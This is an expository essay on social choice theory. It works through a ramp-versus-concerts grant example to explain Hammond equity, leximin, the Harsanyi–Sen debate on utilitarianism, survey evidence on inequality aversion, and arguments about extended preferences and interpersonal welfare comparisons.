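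In larger groups, when two people disagree in this way and everyone else is indifferent, the rule must therefore either always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off one. Arrow calls the first alternative strong equity, and economists also call it Hammond equity, after Peter Hammond. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) distinguishes the two. Hammond equity requires the state that the worse-off person prefers to be at least as good, and strong equity requires it to be better. The same paper defines the older Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same and the two do not change places. That principle does not apply to the grant, because with the ramp Ben loses 30 and Ana gains only 20. Hammond equity applies however much Ben loses, as long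 as he remains better off than Ana.

How does a condition about two people control a choice that affects many? Give Cleo a stake this time, so that the ramp yields 50, 70 and 80 to Ana, Ben and Cleo and the concerts yield 30, 100 and 110. Each step below starts from the state before it:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Why it is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 30 | 100 | 110 | |
| First imagined state | 35 | 60 | 110 | Equity between Ana and Ben |
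| Second imagined state | 40 | 60 | 75 | Equity between Ana and Cleo |
| Ramp | 50 | 70 | 80 | Everyone gains |

Since the last step is a strict improvement, the ramp must rank above the concerts. The same argument would work for a thousand people in Ben's and Cleo's situation, with more steps. Hammond published such a theorem in 1976, and Steven Strasnick independently reached one in his Harvard philosophy dissertation. The Belgian economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers brought the results together in 1977, and Arrow mostly follows their exposition. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of derivation: Hammond's, which starts from an equity condition, and one by d'Aspremont and Gevers, which starts from comparisons of levels. It adds another, based on a principle that limits how far benefits to different people may add up.

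Siding with the better off leads by the same steps to the opposite rule, which gives priority to the best-off person and moves down the list after a tie. Minimal equity excludes that rule, leaving leximin.

For the grant, leximin chooses the ramp because the worst position on the observer's list is Ana's without it. Harsanyi's equal-chance rule chose the concerts, by 65 to 60, but nobody could work out that result from the order of the list alone. If (ramp, Ben) were worth 90 instead of 70, the four positions would stay in the same order, but the ramp would win by 70 to 65.

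### Arrow's reservations about the rule

Arrow admits that his conditions give no independent reason to care about the worst off. Apart from minimal equity, they treat the top and bottom of society alike, a point Robert Nozick had pressed on him. Assuming instead that the best-off person prevails at least once would lead to the opposite rule. Arrow thinks this suggests that minimal equity may be a stronger assumption than it looks. Rejecting the mirror-image assumption means saying that the best-off person must never prevail, and he doesn't think that sounds like a weak claim. One might favor the worst off because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but a ranking of positions doesn't include such comparisons of gains.

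Arrow also worries about how leximin treats small losses to the worst off. Suppose the town could put on the concerts and still afford a narrow path for Ana's wheelchair. If the path served her exactly as well as the ramp, leximin would rank the concerts and path higher, because Ben does better. But if the path were ten centimetres too narrow and left her very slightly worse off, leximin would rank the ramp higher, however much Ben lost and however many people shared his taste. Arrow finds it reasonable that a big enough gain to everyone else should outweigh a small enough loss to the worst off. He states this as a continuity requirement on the goods people receive, such as the width of a path, so it needs no utility numbers. Adding this requirement to his other conditions makes them inconsistent, which gives him another impossibility theorem.

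Arrow's most practical example is saving for later generations. We usually expect them to be better off than we are, so maximin forbids us to invest for them even when they would gain more than we give up. Arrow thinks most of us would consider some of that investment worthwhile. Ranking positions gave him a possible rule of justice, but he didn't think such a ranking could account for all our intuitions about justice.

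### If everyone ranks alike

The theorem also requires everyone to rank positions as the observer does. Arrow gets this agreement by extending the step that counted the capacity to enjoy wine as a good. He includes everything that affects a person's satisfaction in the description of a position, so nothing is left that could make two people rank positions differently. Ana's preference for the ramp becomes the judgment that life with a wheelchair is better with a ramp than without one, and Ben can agree with that as easily as she can.

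The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm made the same move in *Justice et équité* (1971), where he took whatever makes two people's preferences differ and placed it among the things they have preferences about. He called the resulting common ranking a fundamental preference, and thought that for humanity as a whole it would describe human nature. (Some philosophers object that what causes a preference need not be something the preference is about.)

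Arrow supported the idea with a passage from Pascal, who asks whether a man who loves someone for her beauty really loves *her*, since smallpox could destroy her beauty without killing her. Pascal answers that we never love a person, only qualities. Arrow thought this conclusion ought to make us hesitate, and he ended his paper with two difficulties that he suspected might be the same.

If your satisfaction depends on an inner quality that I lack, I don't have the experience to judge it. I can only estimate it, and my estimate may differ from yours. But the theorem requires Ana, Ben and any third person to agree on how (ramp, Ana) compares with (concerts, Ben). If they disagree, someone has to combine their lists, and *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2017) shows that a problem related to the impossibility theorem then returns.

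Arrow's other difficulty would remain even if we knew everything about each other. He writes that reducing a person to a list of qualities is "denying his individuality in a deep sense". If Ana is only a list of qualities, anyone with the same qualities could take her place, and the comparison is never about Ana herself. Arrow said he could not express this well and was not sure he could defend it. He thought a feeling like this explained why he had been so slow to give up using only each person's own ordering, even though he wanted a basis for a theory of justice.

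### Rawls on bare persons

Rawls tried to make the worry precise in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", his chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He describes an imaginary society whose members all accept one ranking of complete positions as their public standard of what is good for people. We can write it as

w = u(circumstances, traits),

where w is a person's overall well-being. Circumstances include property, rights and opportunities, and traits include abilities, desires and the aims that someone lives for. People in this society can move up the ranking by improving their circumstances or by changing their traits, and the formula gives them no reason to hold on to one more than the other. If another person has a higher w, everyone would rather be that person, aims and character included.

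Rawls calls such people "bare persons". They would give up any conviction, attachment or loyalty for a life with greater overall satisfaction. Suppose the town builds the ramp, and a doctor then offers Ben a treatment that would replace his love of music with a love of river walks, which are free, and raise his satisfaction from 70 to 90. A bare person would accept at once, but Ben might well refuse, and most people would understand why.

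Rawls also denies that a common ranking exists in a free society. He imagines one group of citizens who value contemplating nature and caring gently for living things, and another who live for risk, competition and self-discipline. Each group finds the other's way of life distasteful and has to judge it by its own aims. He therefore compares people only by their share of primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which he thinks every citizen needs whatever their aims. His formula replaces the person's traits with a constant that is the same for everyone.

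This protects Ben's love of music from a public ranking of tastes, but it leaves out much of what an observer would want to know about Ana. If she and Ben have equal incomes, rights and opportunities, they rank equally on the index, and her need for a ramp counts only if it shows up as a missing opportunity. Kolm (1997), in *Justice and Equity*, also points out that the index adds up things as different as income, power and self-respect, so someone has to decide how much each counts.

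### What a defender can say

In their introduction to the same collection, Sen and Williams complain that utilitarians treat people as locations of utility, who count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. A defender of leximin can accept part of this, since leximin also judges states only by how well off people are in them. But leximin keeps Ana and Ben separate in a way that matters a great deal to Ana. It never adds their well-being together, so Ben's gain from the concerts cannot offset her loss, as it can when Harsanyi's observer takes an average.

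The defender can also deny that ranking two lives commits anyone to wanting the better one. Kolm rejects the version of extended sympathy that relies on people's wishes to be someone else. Ana might wish to be Ben while Ben wishes to be Ana, and if they swapped, both would want to change back. He instead compares how it feels to be Ana, for Ana, with how it feels to be Ben, for Ben. Ben can then agree that the treatment would make him more satisfied and still turn it down. This is a good answer if the ranking serves only to settle who has the stronger claim to the grant. It is weaker for the society Rawls describes, where people accept the ranking as the whole truth about what is good for them.

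On lives that seem impossible to compare, Kolm replies that justice needs few comparisons and that some are obvious. He asks whether anyone would seriously refuse to say who was happier, a prisoner in Auschwitz in 1943 or a surfer in Malibu. The grant decision needs just one comparison between people. Ana prefers having the ramp, and Ben prefers having the concerts. If the observer adds that Ben without his concerts is better off than Ana without her ramp, Ana's position under the concerts is the worst of the four, so leximin selects the ramp. The observer doesn't need to compare Ben without concerts with Ana with her ramp.

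A defender who takes this line gives up Arrow's proof and must find another reason to put the worst off first, because the proof needs a complete ranking of positions, including imaginary ones like those in the table. The hard cases also remain. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, asks that a public standard of welfare give the things a person wants roughly the importance she gives them, and that it allow for differences among reasonable people. A judgment about Ana's ramp could meet both requirements, but a ranking of the contemplative life against the competitive one probably could not. An observer whose ranking need not be complete can leave those two lives unranked.

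## What did Sen object to in Harsanyi's argument?

Amartya Sen gave rankings of positions their standard form in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He called an observer's ranking of all the pairs (x, i) an extended ordering, and he added a condition to stop observers from bringing their own tastes along. Under this *identity axiom*, for any observer j, any person i and any two states x and y,

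j ranks (x, i) at least as high as (y, i) exactly when i finds x at least as good as y.

The observer therefore decides only how Ana's positions compare with Ben's, not whether she is better off with the ramp or the concerts.

Suppose Ben moves away and Fay, who also uses a wheelchair, takes his place. Both residents now want the ramp, but the music lover, judging by his own tastes, still ranks the concerts higher in each resident's position. By Suppes's relation the concerts are then the more just option, although nobody in town wants them. An observer who obeys the identity axiom must rank the ramp higher for Ana and for Fay, so Suppes's relation can no longer contradict a preference that everyone in town shares.

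Harsanyi's acceptance principle requires the same deference and extends it to gambles, so his observer has to value Ana's smaller ramp at exactly 40, while Sen's only has to place it between 30 and 50. Sen was willing to let an observer reason about gambles in Harsanyi's way, at least for the sake of argument, but he denied that the resulting numbers have to measure how well off anyone is.

### What a gamble measures

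The dispute began with inequality. Harsanyi thought equality of welfare should matter in a social judgment only through its effect on average welfare, and in 1975 he accused Sen of treating utility as if it were money. A cautious person may value a lottery ticket at less than its average payout in dollars, but she can't sensibly value it at less than its average *utility*, because the utility numbers already reflect her caution. Harsanyi thought it was the same mistake to rate a society below its average utility because its utilities are unequal.

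Sen answered in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) that he had never proposed such a thing, and that applying a non-linear formula to von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities would be "grotesque". He called those utilities V-values. They are useful for predicting people's choices under uncertainty, but he saw no reason why someone talking about welfare must be talking about V-values.

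The traveller who gave her city break a 60 shows that the number can differ from how good the trip is for her. She was indifferent between the city for certain and a 60 percent chance of the seaside. She would make the same choices whether the city is six tenths of the way from home to the seaside in how good it is for her, or only four tenths of the way and she hates gambling with her holidays.

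The economist John Weymark developed this objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the reasoning in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). If someone's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms, we can represent them by expected utility, but its logarithm, or any other quantity that rises whenever expected utility rises, represents them equally well. Expected utility is the only one of these that lets us value a lottery by averaging the values of its outcomes, which is convenient but doesn't make it a measure of welfare.

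Suppose, then, that welfare is the natural logarithm of the utility numbers in the original table:

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, utility | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Concerts, utility | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Ramp, welfare | 3.91 | 4.25 | 8.16 |
| Concerts, welfare | 3.40 | 4.61 | 8.01 |

Adding logarithms ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the original numbers. Since 50 × 70 = 3,500 is more than 30 × 100 = 3,000, the ramp yields more total welfare. Harsanyi's equal-chance observer still picks the concerts, because she maximises average utility and nothing about her choices has changed. We can therefore no longer infer from her choice which option does people more good in total.

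This observer is willing to take risks with welfare. An even chance of being Ana at 30 or Ben at 100 is worth 65 to her, and the logarithm of 65 is 4.17. The average welfare of those two lives is only about 4.00. She would therefore turn down a safe life at 4.00, or even a somewhat better one, for this gamble. She violates none of Harsanyi's axioms, though her choice may seem reckless.

Sen made the same point with an example in which the caution runs the other way. He wrote a short dialogue between two speakers, whom Greaves identifies as Harsanyi and Sen, about four positions that fall in the same order as those in the grant example. In the grant's terms, Sen's speaker thinks the welfare levels are 10 for (concerts, Ben), 5 for (ramp, Ben), 2 for (ramp, Ana) and 0 for (concerts, Ana). Total welfare is 10 with the concerts and 7 with the ramp, but he recommends the ramp because he cares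 about how welfare is distributed. When he also obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, his V-values for these positions are 10, 7, 4 and 0, which total 11 for the ramp and 10 for the concerts.

So he is a utilitarian about V-values but not about welfare. His V-values favour the ramp because they already include his concern for Ana. Asked what his welfare numbers could mean if nobody can infer them from his behaviour, he replies that they come from introspection, as do the other speaker's numbers for imaginary choices between being one person and being another. That reply seems fair, since nobody has ever watched an observer choose between a life as Ana and a life as Ben.

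Sen concluded that the sum in Harsanyi's theorem "asserts very little". He complained that one can't settle whether to be a utilitarian by defining utilities so that "the only operation they are good for is addition". *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2016) reports that by 1986 he was describing the impartial observer theorem as "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" and the aggregation theorem as "primarily a representation theorem", meaning a result about how one can write a ranking down. Fleurbaey and Mongin add that economists who disliked utilitarianism tended to accept this verdict without examining it much, while those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it.

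Sen objected to Harsanyi's argument without embracing leximin. He found it appealing that the worse off of two people should prevail when nobody can compare their gains and losses, but he doubted that the same person should prevail against a billion others, as leximin requires.

### Is it only a dispute about words?

In his published reply of 1977, Harsanyi argued that Sen would have us choose policies by adding up people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, as utilitarians do, and then refuse to call those utilities welfare. He could not see the point of this "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, who defends Harsanyi, admits that Harsanyi had failed to grasp what Sen was saying.

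She thinks he had a good reason for failing to grasp it. Utilitarians before the 1940s talked about how much better one life was than another, but they never specified what would make one improvement exactly twice as large as another. On her account, "well-being" as they used it was indeterminate among several scales that rank outcomes in the same order. Harsanyi proposed one way to make it exact and then showed that the overall good is a sum on this scale. If she is right, the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup", because there was no precise older quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with V-values.

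This weakens the charge that Harsanyi made a mistake, and it means the logarithmic scale has no better claim to be the true one than his. But it gives Ana no reason to accept the concerts. If the older idea of welfare allows both scales, the total favours Ben on one and Ana on the other, and someone has to explain why the scale built from gambles should decide. Greaves also sets aside the separate question of how much weight each person gets, which she agrees Harsanyi's theorems leave open.

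Other defenders looked for an answer in measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that Broome and Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't accept that their proposal answers Sen.

### Utilities with a common unit

A recent defence, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026), begins with the unit in which we measure utility, starting from the case of money. Suppose an extra pound raises everyone's utility by one, however much they already have. Then a pound is a common unit, and we can compare Ana's gains with Ben's by how many pounds each gain is worth.

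Caradonna and Raines generalise this to any adjustment to social states that can vary in size. Making an adjustment of size t and then one of size s must have the same effect as making a single adjustment of size t + s. People's utilities are comparable if some such adjustment of size t raises everyone's utility by exactly t, wherever they start. A planner who compares only gains and losses measured in units of this adjustment, and who otherwise meets conditions much like Arrow's, must then add up people's utilities.

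When people's preferences among lotteries are varied enough, the result allows only suitably scaled von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, their logarithms, and a family that combines the two as comparable utilities. It rules out squares, cubes and most other transformations. This partly vindicates Harsanyi, whose critics had called his choice of lottery-based numbers arbitrary.

Unfortunately for Harsanyi, the logarithm is exactly the transformation that reversed the decision about the grant. To see how much depends on the unit, add a third possibility, that the town loses the grant altogether, and score it 0 for both residents. There are now several adjustments that help both of them:

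| One unit of the adjustment | Ramp | Concerts |
|---|---|---|
| Move probability from losing the grant to the ramp | 50/50 + 70/70 = 2.00 | 30/50 + 100/70 = 2.03 |
| Move probability from losing the grant to the concerts | 50/30 + 70/100 = 2.37 | 30/30 + 100/100 = 2.00 |
| Multiply the chances of the ramp and the concerts by the same factor | ln 50 + ln 70 = 8.16 | ln 30 + ln 100 = 8.01 |

The concerts win narrowly with the first unit, and the ramp wins with the other two. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that when several units are available, the planner needs further economic or moral reasons to choose among them.

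Their theorems also rest on substantial assumptions. Utilities must vary smoothly over a continuous range of options and never level off. People's preferences must not be too opposed, because a common unit has to be something that everyone wants more of. If the town could only shift probability between the ramp and the concerts, every shift would hurt either Ana or Ben, so there would be no such unit. The planner may not compare levels of utility, so the theory rules out giving priority to the worst off. Caradonna and Raines set extended preferences aside and don't claim that their numbers reflect what anyone feels. They show when it is consistent to treat two people's utilities as if they shared a unit, whereas Sen had asked whether such utilities measure welfare.

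### Do people treat inequality as a kind of risk?

Harsanyi's observer sees an unequal society as a gamble over whose life she will get, so she dislikes inequality exactly as much as she dislikes that gamble. One can test whether ordinary people think this way. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 300 people in the UK to make choices about inequality and choices about gambles.

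The study described five lives, from A, with a job the person loves and close friends, down to E, with serious illness and constant loneliness. In the personal version, respondents imagined choosing between keeping a middling life for certain and accepting a medical treatment that would probably lead to a better life but might lead to a worse one. In the social version, they imagined being a policymaker who could either give everyone the middling life or choose a policy that would make most people better off and some worse off. The chance of the bad outcome started at 1 in 2 and was lowered in steps, to as little as 1 in a million, until the respondent accepted the treatment or policy.

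In the choice between life C for certain and a gamble between B and D, the median respondent choosing for themselves refused a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life but accepted 1 in 5. When choosing for society, the median respondent refused 1 in 5 and accepted only 1 in 10. Across all the choices that did not involve death, 79 percent were averse to risk for themselves and 87 percent were averse to inequality in society. The aversion to inequality was stronger for 73 percent, although that figure seems to include ties. Neither attitude was clearly connected with politics.

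People who took more risks for themselves also tended to accept more inequality (the correlation was 0.62), but their attitudes to risk and inequality didn't match, as they should have if people saw inequality simply as risk. This counts against inferring someone's view of a fair distribution from the gambles she would take with her own life, and it fits Sen's claim that a concern for distribution is something more than an attitude to risk. It doesn't show that Harsanyi was wrong about how an impartial person *ought* to judge. He could answer that the respondents were inconsistent, or that they were unsure what other people would want and so chose cautiously. Cooper and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation.

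The comparison is also imperfect. The researchers told respondents that the policy would affect them too, without saying how, so the social question mixed inequality between other people with risk to themselves. The personal gambles always came first, and they concerned medicine while the social ones concerned policy. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AI systems deciding for large populations should be more cautious than people are for themselves. That follows only if the extra caution is a considered value and not a side effect of the survey's design.

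Asking people directly suggests that they give less priority to the worse off than gambles imply. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 people in the UK how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels on a scale from 0 to 10. They set the importance of moving from 2 to 3 at 100, and the median answer for moving from 9 to 10 was 49. Adding up the square roots of people's life satisfaction gives a value close to this. By their comparison, if moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in their survey and between about 2 and 12 in the gambles that Cooper and colleagues used.

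A fifth of the respondents said the question made no sense to them, and their answers showed no aversion to inequality. Respondents who understood it better showed more aversion than the sample as a whole. Layard and Oparina's formula is a non-linear function of welfare, the kind of rule Harsanyi thought irrational. But their measure of welfare doesn't come from gambles, so his objection about counting caution twice doesn't apply. If the numbers in the grant table were satisfaction scores out of 100, their square roots would add up to 15.44 for the ramp and 15.48 for the concerts, almost a tie.

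### Wants that shrink to fit

Cooper and colleagues warn that people's reports about their lives depend on what they expect from life. Sen had given this problem much more attention in his writings of the 1980s. People who have been poor, ill or subordinate for a long time often learn to want only what they can get and to take pleasure in small comforts. Philosophers call such wants *adaptive preferences*. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", Sen imagines a disabled man who has no less utility than others because he has a cheerful temperament or has stopped hoping for much.

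Suppose Ana has spent ten years mostly indoors and has come to accept it. Her life is now worth 75 to her with the concerts and 77 with the ramp, while Ben's numbers are still 100 and 70. If we add the numbers, the concerts win by 175 to 147. They also win under leximin, because the worst of the four positions is now Ben's without his music. Because Ana has adapted to her confinement, her stake has fallen from 20 to 2 and she no longer has the priority given to the worst off. An observer who obeys the identity axiom cannot object, since he has promised to rank Ana's prospects as she ranks them.

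An observer could try to correct Ana's preferences, but many disabled people are content with their lives for good reasons, and if he dismisses her contentment as mere adaptation, he may only be putting his own tastes back in. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. On that view, Ana has a claim to the ramp because she can't get into the library, even if she is cheerful about it. Someone still has to decide which abilities count and how much, but doesn't have to judge whether her cheerfulness is genuine.

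### Who may take part in the judgment

Adaptation is hard to notice from inside a community where everyone has adapted. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen distinguishes *closed impartiality*, which draws only on the perspectives of a group's members, from *open impartiality*, which also includes outsiders' views. His main target was Rawls's original position, whose parties all belong to one society. Harsanyi's impartiality is closed in the same way, because his observer has no chance of being anyone outside the group.

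Sen took the open version from Adam Smith, who advised people to examine their conduct as an impartial spectator at some distance would. Smith's example was the killing of newborn children in ancient Greece, which even Athenian philosophers accepted because everyone around them did. An observer with an equal chance of being each Athenian citizen might have accepted it too. Sen calls this failure procedural parochialism, meaning that the procedure is fair among the members but does not correct the prejudices they share.

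Sen also complains that closed groups ignore outsiders whom their decisions affect, such as a wheelchair user from the next village who comes to town every week to shop. Harsanyi can meet this complaint by counting everyone affected among the n. It is harder for him to answer Sen's further complaint that a decision can change who belongs to the group. If the ramp would bring ten wheelchair users to live in the town and the concerts would bring ten musicians, the observer doesn't know which people she has an equal chance of being until she has made her choice.

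Making n larger does not deal with parochialism. A visitor from a town that built its ramps years ago may have no stake in the grant, so she adds no position to the observer's list, but she can offer evidence. She may have known people who said they no longer cared about going out, then changed their minds within a month of being able to. Her report might lead the observer, and perhaps Ana herself, to doubt that the ramp would be worth only 77 to Ana.

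## Can anyone fully take on another person's preferences?

The visitor's report improves the observer's estimate of what the ramp would do for Ana. Harsanyi expected far more from such evidence. He thought that with enough psychological knowledge, every observer would arrive at the same numbers.

### Putting the causes on the list

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, writes the idea as

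Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ).

Aᵢ represents person i's resources. Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics, produced by genes, education and experience, that explain why i's utility function differs from other people's. V represents the laws of psychology and is the same function for everyone, because anything that makes one person's tastes differ from another's is already in R. Someone who knew V could use Ana's circumstances and characteristics to calculate how well off she would be with the ramp, then do the same for Ben.

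Harsanyi admitted that nobody knows V, so observers have to use their own rough estimates of it. He expected significant errors, especially about people from other cultures, and allowed that a few comparisons might be impossible. For example, if some people say they greatly enjoy a kind of abstract art that he can't enjoy however hard he tries, he may never find out whether they do enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he thought such errors didn't make interpersonal comparisons meaningless.

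Kolm's fundamental preference relies on similar reasoning, because it also includes the causes of people's tastes in what they rank. Ana and Ben would each compare having a ramp and everything that made Ana want one with having concerts and everything that made Ben want them. Kolm concluded that they must rank these packages the same way.

The argument has a plausible starting point. If Ana had undergone every influence that shaped Ben, she would have Ben's preferences.

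### A cause is not an object

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, accepts the starting point and denies the conclusion. He imagines someone whose taste for comfort (c) and excitement (e) depends on her age, t. The following formula represents her preferences:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

At 40 she prefers a life with 40 units of comfort and 60 of excitement to one with 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement. At 60 she prefers the second life. The same formula describes her preferences at every age, just as Harsanyi's V describes every person's preferences.

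The formula doesn't tell us whether she would like to be older, because age shapes her preferences here without being one of the things she ranks. With natural logarithms, the comfortable life scores 3.77 when she is 20 and 4.01 when she is 80. If we multiply the whole formula by 100/t, her preferences at each age stay the same, but the score for that life now falls with age, from 18.85 at 20 to 5.02 at 80.

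V has the same defect. We could multiply its values by ten for anyone with Ana's characteristics and leave them unchanged for anyone with Ben's, and V would still correctly predict what Ana and Ben each prefer. This is Jevons's objection again, and even a complete science of how people acquire their tastes would not answer it.

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) borrow another of Broome's examples. Olga values understanding more than high earnings and would rather be an academic, while Neil has the opposite priorities and would rather be a banker. Suppose both get a complete file on the two lives, including the upbringings that made the academic love research and the banker love money. Olga learns that if she were a banker, she would be glad to be one. She still ranks the academic's life, with an academic's values, above the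 banker's life with a banker's values, and Neil still ranks them the other way round, though they agree on every fact in the file. Olga is judging the influences described in the file along with the lives, but her own upbringing still shapes how she judges them. Broome calls it a fantasy to suppose that contemplating a cause of our preferences frees us from its influence.

Broome also considers a different argument, which he finds mixed in with Harsanyi's. If Olga took on every one of Neil's characteristics, nothing of Olga would remain. His life would therefore be exactly as good for her as it is for him, and the same goes for anyone else who imagines living it. Broome agrees, but this is a claim about how good a life is, and it leads to shared preferences only if informed and rational people always prefer the better life. He doubts that there is always a better one. Lives contain different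 kinds of goods, and he sees no scale that ranks every amount of knowledge against every amount of luxury, so Olga and Neil can weigh them differently without either being mistaken.

Broome has no doubt that some people are better off than others. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he argues that such comparisons are incompatible with the view that only preferences can tell us about well-being, and he concludes that the view is false.

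### Becoming someone else

Olga can at least imagine being Neil, but Adler thinks there are many lives that an observer cannot even imagine living. His example is Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, who has to compare a life as Cleopatra with a life as Shakespeare. If she follows Harsanyi's instructions, she must ask whether she would rather be a Ptolemaic queen in the first century BC or the author of *Hamlet*. But a person born in the first century BC would not have been Sue Dean. Adler acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether a date of birth is essential to who someone is, but the same problem arises with any trait that the observer could not have had.

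Sue might leave such traits out and imagine only the rest, such as Cleopatra's wealth and her imprisonment by the Romans. But the missing traits may affect how well the life went, and some of the remaining ones are still hard to imagine having. She might instead pretend to be Cleopatra, as an actor would. Adler replies that people want different things from fiction than from life. Sue may prefer the story of an addict who dies in a street fight just after resolving to quit over the story of a contented accountant, because it is more dramatic. She could also compare only what the two lives feel like from the inside. Shakespeare would then be no better off than a man who writes junk but has exactly the same experiences, including the belief that his plays are great.

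Perfect imagination wouldn't guarantee a useful answer either. Suppose two men committed the same crime, and one is in prison while the other escaped punishment. An observer who believes wrongdoers deserve punishment might prefer to be the prisoner, even though the prisoner is worse off. Adler calls this the "wrong kind of preference" because it reflects the observer's views about justice rather than how well each man's life is going.

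### What care can and cannot settle

Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare Ana's two positions, the observer adopts an attitude of care for Ana alone and asks which position he would want for her. He can do this without becoming her, just as Sue can consider whether it would be better for Cleopatra to die from a snakebite or live on in a Roman prison without supposing that she is Cleopatra. This attitude also rules out the moralist's answer, since someone who cared only about the prisoner would not want him punished for the sake of justice.

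An observer who cares about Ana can still overrule her. He may value health more than she does and want her to have a healthier life when she would choose a more enjoyable one. Adler accepts this, so he does not require Harsanyi's acceptance principle. For readers who want that principle, Adler offers a version in which Ana's own self-interested preference decides how her positions rank. That version protects her from the observer's opinions about health, but the observer no longer needs to care about her, only to know what she prefers.

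The grant decision requires a comparison between Ana and Ben, which caring about them can't provide. An observer who cares only about Ana wants the ramp, and one who cares only about Ben wants the concerts. Adler points out that nobody can hold both attitudes at once, just as nobody can be calm and panicky at the same time. So when the positions belong to different people, he drops sympathy and asks the observer to judge whether Ana with the ramp is at least as well off as Ben without his concerts.

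Adler still describes the whole account as based on sympathy, because the beliefs about well-being that guide our care also guide these judgements. That connection is real, but caring about two people does not show us how their gains compare. A mother may love her two children equally and have no idea which of them would get more out of piano lessons. Taking gambles on Ana's behalf and then on Ben's would not help an observer either, because gambles leave open how one person's scale compares with the other's, as they did for Harsanyi's observer.

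It may also seem circular to explain who is better off by people's judgements about who is better off. Adler compares well-being with colour. An object is red if it looks red to normal observers, and nobody thinks this makes redness mysterious or stops us from finding out what is red. The comparison helps as long as observers agree, as they mostly do about what is red, but Olga and Neil disagree about academics and bankers. Unlike Harsanyi, Adler allows for such disagreement, so he has to find a way to combine the judgements of observers who differ.

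### Preferences that make sense and still do not help

Greaves and Lederman think Adler gave up on the idea of preferring to be someone else too early. They use an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a madman called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that *Heimson* is not Hume, but he would express his delusion by saying "I am Hume". Philosophers need some account of beliefs like this anyway, and the same account will work for preferences.

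One such account describes Heimson's beliefs using pairs of a possible world and an individual in it, which are the same as the positions (x, i). Someone who prefers (concerts, Ben) to (ramp, Ana) ranks two places that a person could occupy in the world, and doesn't have to make sense of the impossible claim that Ana is Ben. Sue doesn't need to forget who she is to have such preferences, because people can prefer what they know to be false, as Arrow's sick man does.

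Greaves and Lederman also object that Adler's comparisons across people are beliefs, not preferences, so these comparisons cannot support a theory that explains well-being by preferences alone. This objection matters less to someone who only needs a defensible decision about the grant.

Greaves and Lederman examine the theory that one state is better for Ana than another if she would prefer it when informed, rational and thinking of her own interests. Harsanyi's followers hope to extend this theory to comparisons between people by using preferences among different people's positions. Greaves and Lederman argue that the extended theory must override what people prefer for themselves, give up most comparisons, or become circular.

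The acceptance principle will override people's own rankings if "informed and rational" means only that they know the ordinary facts and have consistent preferences. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would rather they went unsatisfied. She would then rank being an academic with a banker's tastes above being a banker with the same tastes. Her ranking violates the principle, although she has made no mistake about the facts.

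To see what goes wrong, suppose a town with only two residents must choose between a library and a series of concerts, half jazz and half heavy metal. Gil loves jazz and despises metal, and Hana is the opposite. Each of them wants the concerts, but each thinks the other's taste in music is better left unsatisfied. They might rank the four positions like this:

| | Gil's ranking | Hana's ranking |
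|---|---|---|
| Best | (library, Hana) | (library, Gil) |
| | (concerts, Gil) | (concerts, Hana) |
| | (library, Gil) | (library, Hana) |
| Worst | (concerts, Hana) | (concerts, Gil) |

If we respect what each of them prefers for themselves, (concerts, Gil) is better than (library, Gil), and (concerts, Hana) is better than (library, Hana). Both also rank (library, Gil) above (concerts, Hana), and (library, Hana) above (concerts, Gil). These four judgements form a circle. Gil with concerts is better off than Gil with a library, who is better off than Hana with concerts, who is better off than Hana with a library, who is better off than Gil with concerts. If we build a theory on preferences, we can hardly ignore a ranking that everybody shares, so we have to overrule Gil or Hana about their own life.

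We can avoid the circle by assuming that rational people know which positions are better and never rank a worse one higher. Gil must then accept that the concerts are better for Hana, since she prefers them. But this doesn't settle whether Olga's life is better than Neil's. If the two of them disagree and are both still rational, neither life can be better and the two can't be equally good, because in each case at least one of them would be ranking the lives incorrectly. If even one rational citizen of a country regarded education as a curse, we couldn't say that one person there is better off than another because she has more education. The same would be true of health, pleasure and achievement, so hardly any comparisons between people would remain.

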